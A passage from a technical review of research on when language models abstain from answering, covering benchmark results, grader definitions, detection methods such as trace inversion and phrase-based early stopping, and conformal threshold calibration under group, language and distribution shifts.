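The 24-point figure comes from only two models, and the paper's other results suggest that the size of the drop in recall depends on the training. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had about the same recall as the ordinary models. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered average recall by one point in the 70-billion-parameter version and two points in the 8-billion one.

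When s1.1's reasoning traces were cut off at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose with the limit, while recall stayed level on the GSM8K questions and fell on UMWP, a set of mathematics problems that includes unanswerable ones. o1's recall on GPQA-Diamond was 63 percent at low reasoning effort, 78 at medium and 60 at high, and on two mathematics sets it changed by at most three points. A system prompt that told models to say "I don't know" or ask for clarification raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision.

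### Replies that hedge and answer at once

All these figures depend on what the grader accepts as an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues define it broadly, telling their grader to count a reply that corrects a false premise, answers each possible reading of an ambiguous question, or gives an approximate answer with a warning that it may be out of date. A model can answer and still get credit for abstaining. The grader is also given the label that says whether the model should abstain, which could bias borderline verdicts towards the label and make models look better than they are.

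The Llama grader agreed with human annotators on 88 percent of a sample of replies, all from two models without reasoning training. GPT-4o agreed with them on 89 percent but was stricter about what it counted as an abstention. Of the replies it labeled abstentions, 96 percent were correct, compared with 86 percent for Llama, but it found only 77 percent of all abstentions, compared with Llama's 83 percent. At these rates, GPT-4o would have counted about 17 percent fewer abstentions than Llama in the same replies, so recall figures from studies with different graders are not directly comparable.

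Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, are stricter about false premises. They ask about features that the Minecraft wiki documented only after March 2025, so the answers are missing from the documents the model can search and, ideally, from its training data. One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but Qwen3 32B replied that the item didn't exist and would provide 0, then offered the figure for golden armour. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and do not count it as an abstention, because the model has no grounds for saying the item doesn't exist. Their grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 96 percent of 70 replies. When they counted premise denials as abstentions, their findings about reasoning and release dates changed.

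Counting partial challenges as successes can also double a model's score on a test of nonsense questions. In petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* results, GPT-5.5's chat version clearly rejected 34 of 100 such questions and partly challenged another 39, so counting the partial challenges raises its success rate from 34 to 73 percent.

Graders that search for fixed words make cruder mistakes. *RENDER*, a 2026 paper on testing models' memory, describes a scorer that recognised an abstention only if the word "ABSTAIN" came at or near the start of the reply. In the paper's example, a model first explained why it couldn't tell which device the user had got first, then wrote "ABSTAIN" at the end. The explanation mentioned the reference answer, a Samsung phone, so the scorer recorded a correct answer. Graders could avoid much of this confusion by recording separately whether the reply points out the problem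 with the question and whether it commits to an answer.

### Which findings hold for newer models

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested three commercial models on six of AbstentionBench's datasets. Their abstention recall was:

| Type of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown to anyone | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Too little context about people (BBQ) | 100% | 84% | 96% |
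| Controversial | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Mathematics (UMWP) | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Answer has changed (FreshQA) | 73% | 36% | 20% |

The percentages appear to come from samples of only a few dozen questions each, so small differences mean little. The bottom row may also be unfair to newer models. AbstentionBench labels a FreshQA question unanswerable if its answer changed between October and December 2024, and a model trained on later text may know the new answer.

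On UMWP, each commercial model answered about a third of the questions it should have declined, but never declined one it should have answered. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, declined 93 to 98 percent of the unanswerable questions after each of five kinds of fine-tuning, with a precision of 88 to 91 percent. Model size therefore does not limit recall on these problems.

The finding about scale also held in *DeclineCraft*. Among its 20 open-weight models, larger ones answered more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.60, but size had no significant association with correct abstention. One search of the wiki raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17 to 56 percent. Letting the model request further searches barely improved accuracy and lowered correct abstention to 46 percent, apparently because related but insufficient passages can lead a model to answer.

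The evidence on reasoning is less uniform. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions had a much larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained than the ordinary versions did. They also abstained less reliably than 83 human participants, who spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Roughly the first quarter of the models' traces contained enough to identify the missing information, but the models kept writing.

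In *DeclineCraft*, when models had no documents, turning on reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in eight of the 13, by 14 points on average, and raised it in none. Many of the lost abstentions became premise denials, so this result depends on the grader. With documents, the effect varied by model.

Reasoning training often weakens abstention, but Anthropic's models seem to be an exception. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense questions at least half the time until late 2025, when Claude models began to reject more than 70 percent of them. Arena reports that extended reasoning made most other companies' models worse at rejecting such questions, and infers that developers can train the skill directly.

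Models still detect missing details less reliably than missing objects. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), six models received images with instructions for a robot. They abstained in 41.3 percent of cases where the object was missing, but in only 2.6 percent of cases where the instruction could refer to several objects. In a conversational test in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.78 on answerable questions, 0.79 on unanswerable ones and 0.34 on underspecified ones.

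High scores on labelled tests also need checking, because a question's wording may reveal its label. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to abstain on questions about a robot's surroundings. The models scored almost as well when the researchers removed the images, so they had learned to recognize unanswerable questions by their wording.

### Removing the right option

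*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Abstain-QA for commercial models that do not reveal their token probabilities, so it needs only the model's choice of option. Some of its multiple-choice questions have no correct option, and the paper sorts responses into a table by whether the question was answerable and what the model did. Even GPT-4 had difficulty abstaining. Stricter instructions and prompts for step-by-step reasoning helped. This does not contradict AbstentionBench's results on reasoning training, because prompting an ordinary model to reason leaves its weights unchanged, while training changes them.

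*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to current models and shows why recall alone can mislead. The researchers asked eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced each correct option with a wrong one. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0 percent for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63 percent for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised the rate by at most 11.1 points. ChatGPT Astra had this largest increase, which brought its abstention recall to about 74 percent. But if the two sets are the same size, its precision was only 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent that random abstention would achieve. Most of its abstentions evidently reflect general caution or ignorance of the subject rather than the absence of a correct option.

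### Working back from the trace to the question

A system can also look for defects in the question itself, for example with a separate model call. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a check for contradictions ran alongside the model solving tax problems and could overrule it. The check made the system abstain on 70 to 83 percent of the contradictory cases and lowered accuracy on sound ones by at most 5.1 points.

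Trace Inversion, a post-generation method, instead compares the question the user asked with the one the model seems to have answered. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, describe three steps:

1. The model writes a reasoning trace for the user's question.
2. The model receives only the trace and reconstructs the question it most likely answers.
3. Three checks compare the reconstruction with the original, and the system abstains if at least two find a mismatch. One measures the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, one asks the language model to compare them, and one uses a separate detector, Granite Guardian, to see whether the original supports the reconstruction.

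If the clip question lacked the April figure and the model assumed 48, the reconstructed question would probably include a 48 that the user never wrote. The method could also catch the model that doubled 48 instead of halving it, because its trace would fit a question about twice as many clips rather than half as many. But it would probably miss a mistake in adding 48 and 24, because the reconstructed question would still match the original.

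The researchers tested Trace Inversion on nine datasets with four models, including GPT-OSS-120B. The five baselines used token probabilities, stated confidence, asking the model to review its answer, or other models that gave feedback or argued for a different answer. They measured abstain accuracy, the share of all questions on which the system made the right decision. For an answerable question, abstaining is right if the model's answer would have been wrong. Trace Inversion had the highest score in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, with an average lead of 8.7 points over the best baseline.

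Only three of the nine datasets contain unanswerable questions, so most of that result concerns ordinary errors. The drop in each method's score on those three is more relevant. The baselines scored on average 14 points lower on UMWP than on the other mathematics and knowledge datasets, 20 points lower on the one in reading comprehension, and 16 points lower on the one about bias. Trace Inversion's scores dropped by 3, 5 and 7 points. The method requires a complete trace, a reconstruction and three comparisons for every question.

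### Stopping at words such as "impossible to determine"

Reasoning models often remark that something is missing from a problem and then carry on, so a system can watch for such remarks and stop the trace. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared traces for 400 GSM8K problems with traces for versions of the same problems with information removed. They used the differences to compile 102 phrases that suggest information is missing, such as "impossible to determine". This approach needs only the text of the trace, unlike the value-based rule of Davidov and colleagues, which uses activations to predict success.

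A sound question can also produce a few such phrases, so the system has to learn how many are normal. It does this from the model's traces on sound questions alone. Every 250 tokens, it applies one of two rules. The Maxwise rule divides the number of phrases so far by the number of tokens so far, and stops if the result is higher than nearly all sound traces ever reach. The Renewal rule compares the count with the number expected by that point:

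Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

Here N is the number of phrases in the first t tokens, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between phrases in sound traces. If μ and σ are both 500 tokens, a sound trace should contain about four phrases after 2,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of two. Ten phrases would then give a Z of 3. The system stops when Z exceeds a preset limit.

Xie and colleagues set the limits on GSM8K and tested the rules on 12 reasoning models. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each rule stopped the trace, followed by the percentage of answerable ones on which it did so by mistake:

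| Stopping rule | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace too long | 32 / 5 | 9 / 1 | 62 / 21 | 40 / 13 |
| Answer too uncertain (entropy) | 45 / 5 | 15 / 1 | 55 / 19 | 15 / 3 |
| Renewal | 70 / 4 | 47 / 3 | 71 / 1 | 66 / 1 |
| Maxwise | 71 / 5 | 49 / 6 | 73 / 3 | 75 / 3 |

Telling the models to answer only if confident had far less effect, and they abstained on at most 12 percent of the unanswerable questions. A probe caught more of these questions than the phrases did but transferred badly. With Qwen3-14B on MMLU, the probe stopped 95 percent of the unanswerable traces but also 41 percent of the answerable ones, while Maxwise stopped 86 percent of the unanswerable traces and 6 percent of the answerable ones. Maxwise saved between 41 and 70 percent of the tokens on unanswerable questions. Both new rules did worst on UMWP, where many traces end before the first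 check at 250 tokens.

If 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable and Maxwise performs as it did on MMLU, it would abstain on 38 of the unanswerable questions and 25 of the 950 answerable ones, for an abstention precision of 60 percent.

The rules also work only if the trace contains expressions of doubt and the provider makes it visible. If a model uses 48 as the number of clips Natalia sold in April without flagging the assumption, its trace contains none of the phrases, so neither rule would stop it, though Trace Inversion might still find the invented number.

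## Choosing a threshold that holds on new data

For most of the selective accuracies in earlier sections, researchers adjusted the threshold until the system answered a chosen share of the test questions. A deployed system needs its threshold before the questions arrive, so designers set it using held-out questions, which were not used to train the model or its confidence estimator.

The threshold also has to be applied outside the model, because stating it in the prompt has little effect on how often models abstain. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rates of eight open models by between −0.6 and +4.8 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.75, seven of the eight models scored better when the threshold was applied externally than when it was stated in the prompt.

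### Two promises from 200 held-out items

Suppose a model answers 200 held-out questions and gets 40 wrong. A designer tries four thresholds on the confidence score:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit on the true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| 0.8 | 120 | 6 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 0.7 | 140 | 10 | 7.1% | 11.8% |
| 0.6 | 160 | 16 | 10.0% | 14.8% |

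A fixed abstention rate is easier to promise. To abstain on 30 percent of new questions, the designer picks a threshold of 0.7, because 60 of the 200 scores fall below it. Nobody has to mark any answers, and only the order of the scores matters. The rate would hold even with a poor ranking, but the ranking has to be good if most of the withheld answers are to be wrong. With 200 items, chance alone makes the long-run rate differ from 30 percent by between two and three points on average.

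Davidov and colleagues checked this kind of threshold by randomly splitting their test set in half 20 times for each trained probe. Each time, they set the threshold on one half and measured the abstention rate on the other. The average difference from the target rate was below 1.2 percentage points for every model and dataset.

That check measures only chance variation, because random halves of one test set contain the same kinds of problems, and the same model answers them with the same prompt. If a designer set the threshold on grade-school problems and users brought competition problems, the scores would probably be lower and the system would withhold far more than 30 percent of its answers.

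A fixed error rate is harder to guarantee, and it requires answers that have been marked right or wrong. Suppose the designer wants at most 10 percent of the answers the model gives to be wrong. The loosest threshold that achieves this on the held-out items is 0.6, with 16 errors in 160 answers. But if the true error rate at 0.6 is also 10 percent, about half of new batches of questions will exceed the target. Choosing the loosest threshold that meets the target also favours thresholds that met it by luck.

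### A guarantee, step by step

A stronger method leaves a margin for luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee for image recognition was of this kind, and Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applies a similar one to language models:

1. Assume that the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the combined set is equally likely. The calculation here uses a slightly stronger assumption, that all the questions are independent draws from one population.
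2. Fix the target error rate (here 10 percent), the acceptable chance of failure (5 percent) and a list of thresholds.
3. For each threshold, compute an upper limit on the true error rate. For six errors in 120 answers it is 9.6 percent, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing six or fewer errors would be below 5 percent.
4. Start with the strictest threshold, loosen it until the upper limit exceeds the target, and keep the last one that passed.

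Testing the thresholds in order makes step 4 valid. The procedure can choose a threshold with a true error rate above 10 percent only if the first such threshold on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent.

In the example, thresholds of 0.9 and 0.8 pass and 0.7 fails, so the system answers 60 percent of questions instead of the 80 percent it would answer at 0.6. More held-out items or a tighter bound would narrow the margin. Kotte's simplest bound adds √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of answers and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For 120 answers it adds 12.4 points, so the bound would exceed a 10 percent target even with no errors. In the table's row for 120 answers, the exact binomial limit adds only 4.6 points.

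Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, used the exact limit with a 5 percent chance of failure, but the error rate exceeded their target in 9 to 11 percent of random splits. They blame the small held-out set of about 586 questions, but the exact limit is valid at any sample size for a threshold fixed in advance. A more likely cause is that they tested 100 thresholds and took the loosest one that passed, instead of stopping at the first one that failed. They also counted a split as a failure whenever the measured error rate on its test half exceeded the target, which can happen by chance even when the true rate is below the target.

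Both papers call their method conformal risk control, but the original form of that method gives a weaker guarantee. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), it controls the average loss and works for losses that are monotone in the threshold. The average covers repeated draws of the held-out items as well as new questions, so the threshold from one draw can have a high error rate if thresholds from other draws have error rates low enough to offset it.

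The share of all questions answered wrongly is monotone, because a stricter threshold never adds wrong answers. For this loss, the method adds one imaginary question, answered wrongly, to the held-out set. At a threshold of 0.6 this gives 17/201, or 8.5 percent, which would meet a 10 percent target. But the observed selective risk at that threshold is 10 percent, because it divides the 16 wrong answers by the 160 answers given.

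Selective risk does not always rise with coverage. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct a case where choosing the loosest threshold that passes an earlier method's test fails to keep risk within the limit even on average, although the calibration data and new data come from the same population. Their correction starts from a threshold certified on separate data and loosens it to accept a limited number of additional items. It gains little when the first threshold has only a small safety margin.

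### The least a system must withhold

Some targets are out of reach however good the bound, because selective accuracy cannot exceed base accuracy divided by coverage. For a base error rate μ and a target α, that ceiling gives

abstention rate ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

With a base error rate of 20 percent and a target of 10 percent, any system must abstain on at least 11 percent of questions. The 40 percent in the example is higher because the ranking is imperfect and the sample is small.

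Kotte calculates the minimum share of outputs a model must withhold to meet a 10 percent error target when extracting names from news text. A model with 72 billion parameters and a base error rate of 24 percent must withhold at least 15.6 percent, and one with 3 billion parameters and a base error rate of 42 percent must withhold at least 35.6 percent. Designers can calculate this minimum from a labeled sample before they try any certification method.

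Kotte then tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets of up to 20 percent. The most effective bound certified 80 of them, and none exceeded its target on the test data. Most of the certified combinations came from filling in structured data fields, a task with a base error rate of only 3 percent. On Natural Questions, where the average base error rate was 80 percent, no bound certified any combination.

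### When one group bears the errors

A system can keep its overall error rate under a promised limit while giving one group many wrong answers. For example, if 4 percent of its 900 answers to one group and 40 percent of its 100 answers to another are wrong, its overall error rate is 7.6 percent.

Abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested older image and text classifiers on five datasets chosen because models learn shortcuts on them, such as relying on negation words to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, lowering coverage from 100 to 50 percent raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent for the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 points.

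On photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy even fell as the classifier abstained more. When a classifier relies on a shortcut that fails for a group, it makes confident errors on that group, and these remain because a threshold removes unconfident answers first. Training the classifiers to do well on their worst group largely fixed the problem, and abstention then improved accuracy for every group. But this training requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

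Salem and colleagues show that, for language models, the guarantee on the overall error rate can also fail when the mix of groups changes. They set a threshold on science questions with equal shares of easy, medium and hard ones, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. The overall error rate of Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10 percent target in 47 percent of trials. They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which exaggerates the effect, but the figure was still 31 percent when they used another model's confidence instead.

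Their method sets a threshold for each group and for larger groups that contain it, and divides the acceptable chance of failure among them. Each question gets the most specific certified threshold it passes. On ordinary random splits, this cut failures for Qwen3-4B from 11 percent of trials to none, but coverage fell from 85 to 48 percent. A single threshold with the same coverage protected the worst group just as well, with a failure rate of 1 percent for both methods, so the lower coverage explains most of the improvement. The group method's remaining advantage is that it finds a safe level of coverage by itself.

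### One threshold in 51 languages

A group can also be worse off because it gets fewer answers. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages to commercial models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The models had to pick the user's intent from 59 options, and the system acted only if the confidence was at least 0.9. OpenAI's model picked the right intent for "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with confidence of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively, so the system responded automatically only to the English request.

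All three models had their highest coverage in English. OpenAI's model handled 59 percent of English requests and 36 percent of Swahili ones. The error rate on handled requests was at most 8.2 percent in any language, so measuring selective accuracy alone would miss most of the disparity.

In a smaller test with OpenAI's model, the researchers fitted a threshold to a 5 percent error rate on English requests. On new requests, the error rate exceeded 5 percent in 12 of the 51 languages and reached 11 percent in the worst. Fitting a separate threshold for each language didn't solve the problem. In the larger dataset, error rates under those thresholds still exceeded the target about half the time on new requests, as expected when thresholds leave no margin for chance variation.

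Certifying a threshold requires enough marked answers in each language. With a 5 percent error target and a 10 percent chance of failure, it takes at least 45 answers even if none are wrong, since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1. With 300 marked requests per language, the step-by-step test certified a threshold in 63 percent of cases for Microsoft's model and 55 percent for Perplexity's. For OpenAI's model, it did so in only 18 percent of cases with 500 requests per language.

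Translating the requests into English first helped more. Among requests that a model got right in both languages, the system had handled the English version 9 to 12 percentage points more often on average, and translation cut this gap to about 1 point. When each language had its own threshold for a 5 percent error rate, coverage was still 7 to 14 points higher for English after translation, compared with 17 to 19 points before.

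### New questions, prompts and model versions

Changing the prompt can make a threshold miss its error target even if the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B using a standard prompt and a target error rate of 10 percent, then asked the model to reason step by step. The error rate rose to 20.3 percent. Refitting the threshold on answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7 percent, but coverage fell from 67 to 36 percent. With a formally worded prompt, the error rate was 7.8 percent and the threshold needed no refitting.

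A change of topic can make a threshold too cautious as well as too loose. For Llama 3.1 8B, one set on the broad academic questions of MMLU-Pro answered only 29 percent of the science questions. Refitting restored coverage as marked science questions accumulated:

| Marked science questions | Coverage after refitting |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

If the model is too weak to meet a target error rate, refitting the threshold won't help. Kotte moved thresholds between datasets with a target error rate of 10 percent, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. The base error rates on the new datasets were between 40 and 84 percent, so even a perfect selector would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers.

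The evidence on new model versions is less direct. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), each of five version changes shifted how severely the models graded essays. Essay grades are not confidence scores, but the result suggests that a confidence score may also change meaning after an update. Salem and colleagues recommend refitting even when the only change is storing a model's weights at lower precision.

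Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study how to guarantee both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage when designers have marked answers only for old questions. They assume that the mix of questions changes but the chance of error on a given question does not, so a designer can give more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones. This assumption would not fit a new prompt or model version, which can change the model's answer to the same question. They also prove that if the right weights are unknown and only their maximum is known, no amount of data is enough in general. When they tried to carry a threshold from SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) to NewsQA (questions about news stories), their procedure did not certify one.

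Another approach is to adjust the threshold during use, as answers are graded. Kotte tested a rule of this kind, and it also missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers. But the printed formula lowers the threshold after errors, which would make the system answer more. If the experiments used that formula, the test is weak evidence about adaptive rules.

Kotte's impossibility result does not depend on the formula. If a system learns whether an answer was right only by giving it, and the population can change in any way, no procedure that ever answers can guarantee the target error rate, because the system would have to give answers to find out whether they are accurate enough. A monitor that also received marks for withheld answers stayed within the target on all 16 transfers, and it still answered 65 to 97 percent of the items on easier combinations of task and target.
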